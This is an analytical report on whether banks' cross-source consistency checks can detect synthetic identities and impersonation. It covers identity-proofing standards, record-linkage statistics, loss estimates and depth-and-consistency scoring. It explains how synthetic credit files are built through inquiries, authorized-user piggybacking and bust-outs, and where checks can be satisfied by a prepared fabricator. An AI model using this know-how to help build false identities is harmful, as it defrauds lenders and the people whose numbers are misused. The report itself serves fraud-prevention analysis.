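# Can Cross-Source Consistency Checks Defeat AI-Generated Synthetic Identities and Impersonation?

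## Synthetic identities, impersonation and the checks meant to catch them

A cross-source consistency check tests whether separate records agree about a claimed identity. Banks, lenders and government agencies run these checks when someone new applies for an account, a loan or a benefit, hoping to catch synthetic identities and impersonation. A synthetic identity belongs to no real person and is either entirely invented or a mix of real and invented details. In impersonation, the applicant falsely claims to be a particular real person. Both are older than generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request), but this software makes it much cheaper to produce material to support a false claim.

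Suppose a bank's website receives a credit card application in the name of a 34-year-old woman. It gives her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, which the US government uses to track a person's earnings and benefits. Banks generally have to collect those four details, according to GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The bank can then compare them with other organisations' records. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, an analysis by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, mentions government sources such as public records and Social Security data, and commercial sources such as the files of credit bureaus, utilities and employers. The bank can try to find out whether the Social Security Administration has that name and birth date against that number, whether a credit bureau has a file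 for her at that address, whether an electricity company bills her there and whether an employer pays her.

If all of this agrees, the bank has some reason to believe that such a woman exists, but it has learned very little about whether she filled in the form.

### Does this person exist, and is this applicant that person?

Lenders used to define synthetic identity fraud in different ways, which made their figures hard to compare. In late 2020 the Federal Reserve convened twelve fraud experts to agree on a definition. Its *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as using "a combination of personally identifiable information (PII) to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain. The experts divided this information into two groups. Primary elements, such as a name, birth date and Social Security number, usually identify one person when combined. Supplemental elements, such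 as a postal address, phone number, email address or digital footprint, can support an identity but cannot establish one. Much of the information that consistency checks compare is supplemental.

The experts also listed uses for synthetic identities besides stealing from lenders. Some people want to escape a bad credit record. Others want a job, housing or a bank account that they could not get under their own details. They intend to pay their bills, so a bank that watches only for missed payments would not notice them.

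The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) distinguishes synthetic identities from ordinary identity theft. An identity thief uses Person A's number with Person A's name, while the maker of a synthetic identity may use Person A's number with a false name and other false details. This difference changes what the bank has to find out. When the applicant is an impersonator, the records are true and agree with each other because they describe a real person's life. When the identity is synthetic, the applicant may be the only person who has ever used the name, and the photograph on the driving licence may show the applicant's own face. The Federal Reserve's paper cites a study by ID Analytics, a company that assessed identity risk, in which only half of synthetic identities applied through digital channels. The paper infers that many fraudsters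 pass a bank's identity checks even in person.

The two frauds also differ in timing. An identity thief has to take the money before the victim notices, whereas a fraudster using a synthetic identity can act like a good customer for years.

### NIST's three steps

The usual terms come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose identity guidelines apply to federal bodies and are optional for private firms. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides identity checking into three steps. First, in resolution, the organisation collects enough evidence and personal details to single out one individual among the people it serves, so that it does not confuse two women with the same name. Then, in validation, it confirms that the evidence is genuine and checks the personal details against outside records. Finally, in verification,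 it establishes that the applicant is the person to whom the issuer gave the evidence.

FinCEN's *Prepared Remarks Identity Project Colloquium* (2024) illustrates the last two with a visit to a bank branch. Validation is the clerk checking whether your licence is real, and verification is the clerk comparing its photograph with your face. For online verification, the applicant may return a code that the organisation sent to a phone, log in to an existing bank account, report the value of a small test payment, or submit a facial image for comparison with the one on the licence.

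Cross-source consistency checks belong to validation. It follows that they bear quite differently on the two frauds. A bank has to stop a synthetic identity at resolution or validation, because by the time it reaches verification there may be no rightful owner for the applicant to fail to resemble. Impersonation is the other way round. A competent impersonator presents a real person's details, which will pass validation as they should, and only verification stands in the way. (FinCEN's statistics use "impersonation" more loosely, for a range of deceptions that defeat validation, synthetic identities included.)

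NIST's guidelines set three levels of assurance, and even the lowest is meant partly to protect against synthetic identities. At that level, the organisation must check all core attributes, the minimum set of personal details it needs, against an outside source and take some steps to connect them with the applicant. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter verification. The highest requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant on site, and at least one biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint.

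The checks then depend on which outside sources count, and Temoshok and colleagues allow two kinds. An authoritative source is "the issuing source of identity evidence or attributes", or a service that "has direct access to the information maintained by issuing sources". A state motor vehicle department is authoritative for driving licences, and the Social Security Administration for Social Security numbers. A credible source either has "attribute information that can be traced to an authoritative source" or maintains information "obtained from multiple sources that is correlated for accuracy, consistency, and currency". The guidelines also require a credible source to be under regulatory oversight, such as under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs US credit bureaus.

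The second half of that definition makes cross-source correlation part of the standard. A company can qualify as a credible source by comparing several records of a person and finding that they match, without tracing any of them back to an issuer. The definition requires multiple sources but not that they obtained the fact independently, and how credit files are created shows why that requirement might be useful.

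### How an invented person acquires a credit history

The Federal Reserve's *When Payments Fraud Wears a ‘New Face’* describes how a synthetic identity becomes established in US consumer credit. Someone combines a valid but unused Social Security number with fictional details and applies for a small loan or card. The number often belongs to a child, or to an elderly, homeless or imprisoned person, who is unlikely to check a credit report and notice. The lender asks a credit bureau about the applicant, the bureau has no history to report, and the lender typically refuses. But the inquiry itself creates a credit file, so the next lender to ask will find that the bureau has a record of the applicant.

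Eventually a lender approves the synthetic identity for a small line of credit. The person behind it makes payments on time for months or years, and gets higher limits and more accounts. A faster way to build a credit history is to have a cardholder add the identity to an existing account as an authorized user. US card issuers allow this, and in many cases the added person's credit file takes on the history of the account, so an identity that is a few months old can show years of someone else's good credit history. Sometimes the cardholder is an older synthetic identity. Finally, the person behind the identity borrows up to the limit and abandons the identity, which the industry calls a bust-out. FiVerity, a company that sells fraud detection to banks, reported that the synthetic accounts it studied had an average credit score of 742, which is a good score, and that the average theft from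 a mature account was about $90,000.

The resulting file can be built without generative AI, and almost nothing in it is forged. A lender did make an inquiry, other lenders did lend, and someone repaid them on time. If a new bank compares the bureau's file with the lenders' records, they will agree, because the bureau got its information from those lenders.

### How much of it there is

Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of nearly two hundred. GAO gives $182 million for 2021, while the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives more than $35 billion for 2023. The two figures measure different things, and two years of growth cannot explain a gap that large.

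The $182 million comes from FinCEN, which found about 3,000 reports involving synthetic identities among the suspicious activity reports that financial institutions filed in 2021. It is the amount the institutions called suspicious, not the amount they lost. It could be too high, because it may include failed transactions and count some money twice. However, it leaves out cases where the institution never suspected that the customer did not exist. FinCEN also counted about 423,000 reports of false records that year, worth $45 billion, and some of these presumably involved synthetic identities. GAO thinks the $182 million probably understates the true cost, since many cases go undetected and are recorded as credit losses.

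The $35 billion comes from FiVerity. Neither the Boston Fed nor the Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats*, which repeats the number, explains how FiVerity arrived at it. FiVerity based its earlier estimate, $20 billion in 2020, on the confirmed synthetic profiles in its own fraud network. Scaling those up to a national total depends heavily on how typical the network is and on how many undetected cases one assumes for each detected one. FiVerity also has a commercial interest in the problem being large. The estimate may still be right, but it is much less certain than its use by a central bank suggests.

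Other estimates fall in between. The consultancy Auriemma Group put the cost to US lenders at $6 billion in 2016. TransUnion, a large credit bureau that also sells fraud detection, measures exposure, which is roughly what lenders stand to lose on accounts it believes are synthetic. It put this at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024 for credit cards, retail cards, car loans and personal loans. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* gives a figure of $2.4 billion for the end of June 2026. If both figures cover the same kinds of credit, exposure fell by about a quarter in eighteen months, while generative AI improved a great deal. Perhaps lenders have become better at refusing synthetic identities, or perhaps TransUnion recognises fewer of them, since it cannot count those it fails to detect.

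GAO's *Highlights of a Forum* (2017) described the scale of synthetic identity fraud as unknown, and that still seems about right. There is reasonably good evidence for a few billion dollars of identifiable exposure in US consumer credit, but much higher estimates depend on assumptions about undetected cases.

Lenders fail to recognise these losses even afterwards, mainly because nobody complains. A victim of impersonation eventually sees a strange bill and calls the bank, but a synthetic identity has no such victim watching the account, and the child whose number it uses may not find out for a decade. The lender sees a customer who paid reliably for a long time and then stopped. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* points out that this looks just like bankruptcy, hardship or bad budgeting, so the lender writes the money off as ordinary bad debt.

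The mistake affects more than the statistics. The lender does not look for other accounts with the same address or device. If it trains a fraud-detection model on its past cases, the model learns to treat the synthetic customer's behaviour as normal. The credit file also survives, and although it now shows an unpaid debt, it still records the synthetic customer as a real person.

### One author for the whole history

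According to the Federal Reserve, generative AI can produce convincing birth certificates, pay stubs, bank statements and utility bills. The Boston Fed adds that it can create records of synthetic parents, but is still fairly optimistic about detection. It argues that synthetic identities "by their nature have far less depth than a real person's", meaning that they have less recorded history and it doesn't go back as far, and that a bank can use AI to look for what is missing.

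That argument is strongest when a person's records come from many sources. An employer, a landlord, a phone company and a licensing office each write down the little they know, for their own purposes and years apart, so agreement among their records is hard to fake. What happens to the checks when one source can write all the history a bank can see?

Some people think a real past is too large and tangled for anyone to fake well, even with AI, while others think AI has already made it easy. Some would rather ask the issuer of each document directly than judge histories, and others would look for signs that a single author invented many different people. Choosing among these approaches requires knowing who can add or change records in the sources, whether anything ties a history to the person presenting it, and how many honest applicants with short or untidy records the check would reject.

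## How records are matched and how much a match proves

Before a bank can check whether several records agree about the 34-year-old applicant, it has to work out which records are about her. The credit bureau may still have her maiden name, the electricity company may have her previous address, and her employer's payroll office may have swapped the day and month of her birth. Other women may share her name. Deciding which records refer to the same person is called entity resolution, or record linkage, and every cross-source consistency check depends on it.

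*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field by Binette and Steorts, describes a 1946 paper in which Dunn imagined each life as a "Book of Life", with its pages scattered among birth, marriage, health and death records. Dunn called assembling the pages record linkage, and saw it as the mainly administrative job of putting everyone's birth certificate number on every record and keeping a central index. A reliable number still makes matching much easier. But many organisations do not hold one or may not share it, and in synthetic identity fraud the number is often the one detail taken from a real person.

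### From scattered records to one person

A matching program starts by cleaning the data. It splits each address into house number, street and town, writes out abbreviations, and puts all the dates in the same format.

Next the program decides which records to compare. A single file of ten million people contains about fifty trillion possible pairs, far too many to examine. Blocking reduces the number by comparing only records that have something in common, such as a birth year and the first letter of a surname. But if one of those details is wrong, the program will never compare two records that belong to the same person. Programs therefore often use several blocking rules and compare any pair that satisfies at least one. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) searched a million voter records with five such rules, which captured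 the right record for nearly every voter.

The program then compares each remaining pair field by field. Exact comparison works for sex but is too strict for names. Alternatives include counting the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, and the Jaro-Winkler score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the names share letters in similar positions. Both cope well with typing errors, but neither accounts for how people use names. In Dasanaike's example, "Robert" and "Roberta" are probably two people but score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50. Language models can do better because their training text refers to the same people and places in many ways.

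After that, the program turns the comparisons into a score for each pair and links the pairs that score above a threshold. Finally, it gathers the linked pairs into clusters, one for each supposed person. If the bureau's record matches the employer's, and the employer's matches the electricity company's, all three should describe the same woman, even if the bureau's and the electricity company's records look rather different. Clustering recovers links the program would otherwise miss, but one wrong link can merge two people's records.

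Binette and Steorts write that most organisations still score pairs of records with hand-written rules, such as requiring the birth year and city to agree. Rules are easy to understand and quick to run, but probabilistic methods have done better in several comparisons. They also let us estimate how much a match proves.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out how much each agreement should count. Their model uses two probabilities for each field:

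- m is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person.
- u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free matching software from the UK Ministry of Justice, describes m, the probability that two records of the same person agree on a field, as largely a measure of data quality. It describes u, the probability that records of two different people agree, as a measure of coincidence. For birth dates, m is below 1 because people make typing errors, and for postcodes it is lower still because people move. Two strangers have about a 50% chance of being the same sex, so agreement on sex is very weak evidence. But a thirty-year span contains about 10,000 possible birth dates, so two strangers of roughly similar age have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing one.

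The weight of an agreement is log2(m/u), and each additional point doubles the odds that the records belong together. The weight of a disagreement is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. If the fields are independent, the program can add the weights.

Suppose the bank searches for its applicant in a file of 10 million people that contains exactly one record of her. The figures here are illustrative.

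| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 9,700 | +13.2 | −5.1 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | 800 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is hers are about 1 to 10 million. If all three fields agree, we multiply those odds by 95, 9,700 and 800, or about 737 million. This raises the odds to about 74 to 1, a probability of 98.7%.

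A factor of 737 million leaves odds of only 74 to 1 because there are 10 million strangers whose records could match hers by chance. About ten of them will share her surname and birth date, and about one in a thousand of those will also share her postcode, so we should expect 0.01 false matches on all three fields. Her own record agrees on all three 74% of the time, and 0.74 is 74 times 0.01. If she has moved and a record matches on surname and birth date but not postcode, the odds are about 54 to 1 against it being hers, because about ten strangers fit about as well.

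Sometimes m and u are estimated from a sample of pairs that people have labelled by hand. More often, a program estimates them from unlabelled data. It predicts which pairs match, calculates m and u from those predictions, uses the values to improve the predictions, and repeats until little changes. The program can also account for how common a value is, since two records that agree on "Xander" are more likely to belong to the same person than two that agree on "John".

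Fellegi and Sunter's method classifies each pair of records as a link, a possible link or no link, and a person reviews the possible links. An organisation first chooses how many wrong links and missed links it will tolerate. Fellegi and Sunter proved that setting two thresholds on the total weight then sends the fewest pairs to the reviewer. Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, notes that this holds only if the probabilities are right.

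They are often somewhat wrong, because the fields are not independent. Twins have the same birth date, usually the same surname and, for years, the same postcode. The calculation above would put the odds at 74 to 1 that one twin's record belonged to the other. Statisticians have known about this since at least 1975, and some models allow for fields that tend to agree together. Binette and Steorts cite a comparison which found that these models help when the fields are not very distinctive but make little difference otherwise.

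### How often matching goes wrong

A matching program can link records that belong to different people, or fail to link records that belong to the same person. Precision is the share of its links that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches it finds. Many studies combine the two into a score called F1, which is high only if both are high.

In 1959 Newcombe and colleagues made the first computerised attempt at matching records, linking 34,138 births in British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Binette and Steorts report that Newcombe's team found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of the team's links were wrong. The computer processed ten records a minute.

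Modern programs get similar results when the records are tidy. Dasanaike took 2,000 North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025, and used only name and birth year to look for each of them among a million voters. The state's voter number showed which links were correct. Two programs based on the Fellegi-Sunter model, fastLink and Splink, each found about 96% of the voters, with precision of 97.3% and 98.4%. Two methods that use language models did about equally well: Dasanaike's own EnsembleLink, which combines small language models with letter-by-letter comparison, and fuzzylink, which uses GPT-5.2 to label example pairs.

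Language models help much more when the records are in different scripts. In a test that linked names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms, fastLink and Splink found fewer than 5% of the matches, while EnsembleLink, which uses language models, found about 70%.

A second version of the voter test is more relevant to invented applicants, who have no true record to find. Dasanaike removed the true record for one voter in five, so the correct answer for those voters was "no match". The programs still linked some of them to a stranger: 1.0% with fuzzylink, 1.8% with fastLink, 6.5% with EnsembleLink and 8.8% with Splink. These rates depend on each program's matching threshold, and a bank that also had a full birth date and a Social Security number should do better.

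In *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) studied messier records from two hospital systems in Los Angeles. They tried to identify which of 849,157 patients in one system had also been treated in the other. They compared two tools, a points-based module in the hospitals' record software and a commercial machine-learning tool, and reviewed 1,200 pairs by hand. Reviewers found no errors in the commercial tool's matches at its strictest threshold, but its recall was only 30.6%. Its precision was 99.4% and its recall 92.2% at the middle threshold, and 98.7% and 96.8% at the loosest. The points-based module had precision of 99.6% and recall of 61.5%. True recall is probably lower in every case, since the study could count only matches that at least one of the tools had found.

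The false matches in the hospital study mostly involved twins, or people with similar common names who happened to share a birth date. Missed matches came from misspellings, compound surnames, and new phone numbers or addresses. This means that when a source fails to confirm an applicant, she may well be in its files under slightly different details. (What a strict threshold does to honest applicants is the subject of a later section.)

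Errors also vary with the source. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Fellegi-Sunter model to four sets of Indiana health and government records. Reviewers judged 62,000 pairs by hand. Recall ranged from 70% to 97% across age groups and sources, and was lowest in records of newborns and in the Social Security Administration's death file. Accuracy fell where fields were missing or disagreed. The reviewers disagreed with each other on 3.9% of the pairs, so the standard used to measure accuracy is itself slightly uncertain.

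The closest public test to a bank's own work uses sanctions lists, which banks must check their customers against. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources. A rule-based matcher already in everyday use found 99.4% of the true matches, but only 84.5% of its links were correct. It gave a score of 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list with the same name, even though their national ID numbers and fathers' names differed. Its F1 score was 91.3%, only slightly above the 87.0% that answering "match" every time would have scored. GPT-4o reached 99.0%. A third of the pairs were easy positives that followed automatically from other matches, which raises every method's score, but the gap between GPT-4o and the rule-based matcher is still large.

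Larger language models are not always better at matching records. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did 1,215 runs in which they trained language models of different sizes and designs to match records. When the test data differed from the training data, the larger models tended to rely more on superficial patterns that had happened to work in training, and their precision suffered. The records described products, software, publications, books and films, so the finding may not hold for records about people.

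Language models can also go wrong when the evidence is too thin to decide whether two records match. In *ProfileFoundry*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave three models a customer's file and a possible match from a watchlist, and let them answer "match", "no match" or "escalate", which passes the case to a person. With complete evidence, the models were right at least 95% of the time. In another 160 cases, the file did not contain enough to decide, so the correct answer was "escalate". Kimi-K2.6 declared a match in 38% of these, GPT-5.4 in 7.5% and Grok 4.3 in 0.6%. GPT-5.4 was also too cautious, and escalated 80% of a small control group that it could have decided. This was only a pilot, but it suggests that a high score on ordinary matching is a poor guide to whether a model will notice that it lacks evidence.

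### From "the same person" to "a real person"

A correct match shows that two records describe the same person, but that person may be fictional. For example, a good matching program will correctly link a synthetic customer's card account to the credit file in the same name.

None of Fellegi and Sunter's three decisions means that a record belongs to no real person. A record that links to nothing is usually taken to belong to someone new. A credit bureau makes roughly this assumption when it opens a file after a first inquiry.

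To measure how strongly agreement supports the claim that someone exists, we instead compare how probable a result is if the identity is real with how probable it is if the identity is fabricated. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 1 applicant in 100 is fabricated, so the starting odds that an applicant is real are 99 to 1. The bank asks five sources about one applicant. Each source confirms a real person with probability 0.9, since some real people are missing from its files or appear under different details. It confirms a crude fake with probability 0.2, perhaps because the invented details happen to fit somebody. One confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

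These numbers are also illustrative. We can multiply the ratios together only if we assume the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the applicant is real, one source's answer doesn't help us predict another's. The table shows what happens when all five sources confirm her.

| How often sources confirm a fabricated identity | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that the applicant is real |
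|---|---|---|
| All five: 0.2 | 1,845 | about 183,000 to 1 |
| Four: 0.9, as for real people; one: 0.2 | 4.5 | about 446 to 1 |
| All five: 0.9 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| All five: 0.98 | 0.65 | about 65 to 1 |

Five confirmations are close to proof that a person is real when the only fakes are crude. But if a fabricator can make four of the sources confirm as often as they would for a real person, only the fifth gives the bank any evidence. If the fabricator can do this with all five, the confirmations give no evidence at all. The bank sees the same five confirmations in all three cases.

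In the bottom row, complete agreement slightly lowers the odds that the applicant is real. Real people's records are untidy, and with these numbers only 59% of real applicants would get all five confirmations. A fabricator who makes the records more consistent than real ones would get all five about 90% of the time. One missing record would therefore count in the applicant's favour, but a bank could not rely on that for long, because it is easier for a fabricator to leave a record out than to put one in.

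How hard sources are to get into matters much more than how many there are. Adding ten sources that confirm fabricated and real people equally often would leave the odds that a person is real unchanged. A single source that confirmed only 1 fake in 100 would multiply those odds by 90, about as much as three of the sources in the top row combined.

If the sources are not independent, the top row can be badly wrong even for a crude fake. In the extreme case where all five copied from one original, they should together count as a single factor of 4.5, which gives odds of 446 to 1 instead of 183,000 to 1. A later part of this report covers how often real sources depend on each other.

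The starting odds also matter. If organised fraudsters have targeted the bank's website and 1 applicant in 5 is fabricated, the odds that an applicant is real start at 4 to 1. Five confirmations, four of them from sources that a fabricator can satisfy, would raise them only to 18 to 1. Odds as high as 183,000 to 1 still concern only whether such a woman exists, not whether she is the applicant.

The table's 0.2 for a crude fake is probably too high for most sources. The voter test suggests that a source with only a name and birth year to go on would confirm a fake by chance between 1% and 9% of the time. If so, agreement among independent records is even stronger evidence against careless fraud than the table implies. We have much less evidence for the 0.9 and 0.98 for a fabricator who has prepared.

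### What the test data leave out

Most tests of matching programs use records with accidental errors, partly because the field grew up around censuses, hospitals and statistics offices, where hardly anyone was trying to deliberately falsify their records. Real records are also hard to share, so researchers often use simulated ones.

The most ambitious simulation is pseudopeople, which Haddock, Pletcher and colleagues at the University of Washington describe in *Simulated data for census-scale entity resolution research without privacy restrictions* (2024). It simulates the entire US population over a period of more than twenty years. People are born, move house, change jobs and die, and their details appear in imitation censuses, surveys and tax forms. About 4% of births are twins, which the team expected to be particularly hard to tell apart. Researchers can test a matching program on hundreds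 of millions of simulated people, knowing which records belong to the same person.

The pseudopeople software adds errors before anyone tries to match the records. *Column-based Noise* lists typing errors, swapped days and months, nicknames, misheard names, blanks and wrong digits, most of which affect 1% of entries by default. Two of the listed errors look a little like fraud. Some simulated people give a fake name because they do not want to share their own, and some workers without a Social Security number have someone else's, or a made-up one, on their tax forms. But the software adds errors to each column separately, so a mistake in someone's first name doesn't make a mistake in their surname more likely. Nobody in the simulation invents a name, birth date and address that fit together and then gives them to a bank, an employer and a phone company.

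Accidental errors make records of the same person look different, so researchers have spent decades developing programs that overlook small disagreements. A fabricator, however, creates records that agree with one another about a person who doesn't exist. A program that performs very well on simulated censuses has never been tested on such records, and there is no reason to think that its measured error rate would apply to them.

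*ProfileFoundry* shows how easily one author can make invented records agree. Selvam and Ghosh used a rule-based program to generate 100,000 imaginary adults for research, with households, employers and about 709,000 dated events such as moves and job changes. They ran their full set of consistency checks on 90,000 of these people, and all passed. They note that this proves only that the records obey the program's own rules. No credit bureau or employer has any record of these people, so if a bank asked outside sources about them, any confirmation would be a coincidence. The result does show that a bank learns almost nothing from finding that the documents an applicant supplied agree with one another.

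Research on fraud has not filled the gap either. *AI-Based Identity Fraud Detection* (Zhang, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and sorts their methods into three groups: recognising faces and other biometrics, spotting visual signs of forgery, and noticing unusual behaviour after login. None of the groups covers comparing records across sources. The review's search may have missed some relevant work, and banks and credit bureaus presumably know more than they publish. The sanctions data include people with strong reasons to hide, but Smith and colleagues state that their benchmark does not cover deliberate evasion.

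A bank could try to measure the missing number itself by taking the synthetic identities it has already caught and counting how many each source had confirmed. The answer would probably be too low, because the bank is least likely to have caught the identities that every source confirmed.

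## The case that real histories are hard to fake

The most optimistic view is that even a well-prepared fabricator will usually fail these checks, because nobody can go back and live an ordinary life. The fullest public statement of this view is *Fighting back against synthetic identity fraud*, an article published by the management consultancy McKinsey in January 2019. The Boston Fed made much the same argument in April 2025, when generative AI was already in wide use.

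McKinsey gives the example of a real teacher, who might have a ten-year-old student loan, a phone record, a couple of past employers, several previous addresses, an old email account and some property records. The Boston Fed's examples include utility bills, fishing licences and fantasy football championships. People buy fishing licences for reasons other than proving their identity, so an old licence is fairly good evidence that its holder is real.

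Someone inventing a person today can write a ten-year life story in minutes, but cannot add a ten-year-old entry to a state's vehicle register without compromising the register. Otherwise, they would have to wait or take over an identity that already has a past. They also don't know which sources a bank will check, so they have to prepare for many even though the bank will use only a few. In the odds calculation above, one source that confirmed only 1 fake in 100 provided about as much evidence as three weaker ones. Old records that an applicant cannot influence may well confirm as few fakes.

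### Depth and consistency

McKinsey turns this argument into two kinds of measurement. Depth features measure how far back a person's records go, such as the age of their first loan, their email address, or their oldest offline event, like registering a car. The last is probably the most useful, since anyone can open an email account for free, while registering a car involves a government office.

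Depth is of little use until the bank compares it with the applicant's age. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) gives the example of a 40-year-old whose credit file is six months old. A file that short would be normal for a student. The order in which records appear can also help. Most people born in the US have a birth record and a driving licence before they apply for credit, whereas synthetic identities reportedly tend to appear first in a credit bureau's records.

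Lenders used to be able to compare a Social Security number with the applicant's age and birthplace, because the first three digits showed where the government had issued it and the rest gave some idea of when. In 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random, which removed the check for new numbers. An adult with a number issued after 2011 is still unusual, but many recent immigrants have one.

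Consistency features measure whether the same details appear together across sources. A bank can search for its 34-year-old applicant's name and see whether several databases list the same address and phone number for her. It can also run a reverse match, searching for the phone number to see whose name is attached to it. Reverse matches are useful when someone has combined an invented name with a real phone number. A search for the name may find nothing, as happens with some honest people, but a search for the number may find a different owner.

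A depth check can flag an identity made up last month, but it will probably miss a person who changes a digit of their own Social Security number to escape a bad credit record, because nearly everything else about them is true. Only a consistency check is likely to detect that their name and birth date usually appear with another number.

McKinsey expects most synthetic identities to look inconsistent, because only their real details also appear in other databases. But it adds that a wholly invented identity may be too consistent, with no change of address, email or anything else for several years. Real records are messier, which is why, in one case of the calculation above, complete agreement slightly lowered the odds that an identity was real.

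It is unclear how well McKinsey's own method would catch an over-tidy history. The method gives each person an overall score, and a lower score means a higher risk, so a history with perfect agreement would look very safe unless some features count a lack of change against the applicant. The article does not explain whether any do.

### What McKinsey's demonstration found

McKinsey tried the idea on 15,000 profiles from a consumer-marketing database. It looked these people up in nine outside sources, which covered social-media accounts, email addresses, mobile and landline numbers, financial behaviour, property and other information. McKinsey used the more than 22,000 data fields these sources supplied to derive about 150 measures of depth and consistency that it could apply to everyone in the sample, and combined them into a score.

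A low score does not always indicate a fake identity. Someone who has just left school may have a new email address, no loans and no property. McKinsey used machine-learning models to recognise such cases and adjust their scores, so that the method would not flag every young applicant as suspicious.

85% of the profiles had high depth and consistency, 10% fell just outside the normal range, and 5% looked suspicious. One suspicious profile belonged to "John". His phone number led to two different names, his email address was less than three months old, and his oldest offline record was less than a year old.

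McKinsey proposed using the score to decide who has to go through slow and intrusive checks, rather than to reject everyone like John. A bank would give credit immediately to people with high scores, perhaps with a higher limit than a first-time borrower normally gets. It would give people with low scores little or no credit until it had checked them in other ways, such as by inspecting their documents in person, confirming their income with someone else or comparing their face with their licence photograph. Most customers would not have to go through these checks.

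This is good evidence that a bank could find a substantial trail for most people, but the 85% may be too high for applicants in general. Marketing databases cover people who already have addresses, phones and buying habits, so people with few records were less likely to be in the study. McKinsey also chose the nine sources that held the most information on its sample.

The main weakness is that McKinsey reports no test of the scores on identities known to be synthetic, so we do not know how many of the suspicious 5% were invented, or how many invented people were among the 85%. The article does not give the share of synthetic identities that the method flags (the detection rate) or the share of real people that it flags (the false positive rate).

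To see how much this matters, suppose that 2% of the 15,000 profiles, or 300, were synthetic. (This is an assumption, but Cook and Gutierrez, in *The State of Synthetic Fraud*, a white paper from the identity-checking company Socure, estimate that between 1% and 3% of US bank accounts belong to synthetic identities.) McKinsey's method flagged 5%, or 750 profiles. Here are two ways that could have happened:

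| | An excellent score | A worthless score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic identities flagged | 300 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Real people flagged | 450 of 14,700 | 735 of 14,700 |
| Total flagged | 750 | 750 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 5% |

McKinsey would have reported the same 5% for the worthless score, which picks people at random, as for the excellent one. I would be surprised if a score built from 150 sensible measures did no better than chance, but the published result does not rule that out. Even the excellent score flags more real people than synthetic ones.

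McKinsey partly explains the omission. It says banks have uncovered too few synthetic identities to train a machine-learning model, which is one reason it looked at depth and consistency instead of copying the patterns of past fraud. The same shortage makes the scores hard to test. McKinsey suggests that a bank might find likely cases among unpaid accounts that were less than two years old and had little activity, and whose owners hit the credit limit and then could not be reached. Some of those owners would be real people in trouble, so the accounts would make a rather unreliable test set.

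### Rules that reward a long history

Some governments have written the same idea into their rules. The British government's *How to prove and verify someone's identity*, usually called Good Practice Guide 45, advises organisations to check that a claimed identity "has existed over time". This "activity history" check is meant to reduce the risk of accepting a synthetic identity or a dead person's identity.

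The organisation looks for records of regular dealings with others, such as card transactions, electricity payments, foreign travel, employment or school records. It then gives the history a score of up to 4. In the November 2024 version of the guide, the score depends on how long the dealings go back and on how carefully the other party checked who the person was:

| How the other party checked identity | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
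|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Followed a published policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Followed the Money Laundering Regulations | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compared appearance or biometrics with an official source | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose our applicant has spent three years buying things from an online shop that never checked who she was. That history scores 3. Travelling abroad over the last three months, with border officers comparing her face with her passport, would also score 3, and six months of such travel would score 4. Under the guide, an organisation that cannot find out what checks the other party made should assume there were none.

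The guide therefore gives weight to the age of a history, but more to who checked the person along the way. This seems sensible, because time alone is a fairly weak obstacle to someone who can open an account and leave it running. However, the table scores the kind of check the other party carried out, not whether the check worked. Banks have to follow the Money Laundering Regulations, so if one bank is fooled and the synthetic customer uses the account normally for a year, that history earns the maximum score at the next organisation. The score also covers only one part of the process. The guide has separate checks for known signs of fraud and for whether the identity belongs to the applicant, and some combinations of checks it accepts don't include activity history.

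Canada uses a simpler test. According to *Verifying the identity of a client*, by the country's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, a business can identify someone from a Canadian credit file if the file is at least three years old and draws on at least two active tradelines. Tradelines are accounts listed in a credit file, such as a mortgage, credit card, student loan or utility account. The name, address and date of birth in the file must match those the person gave.

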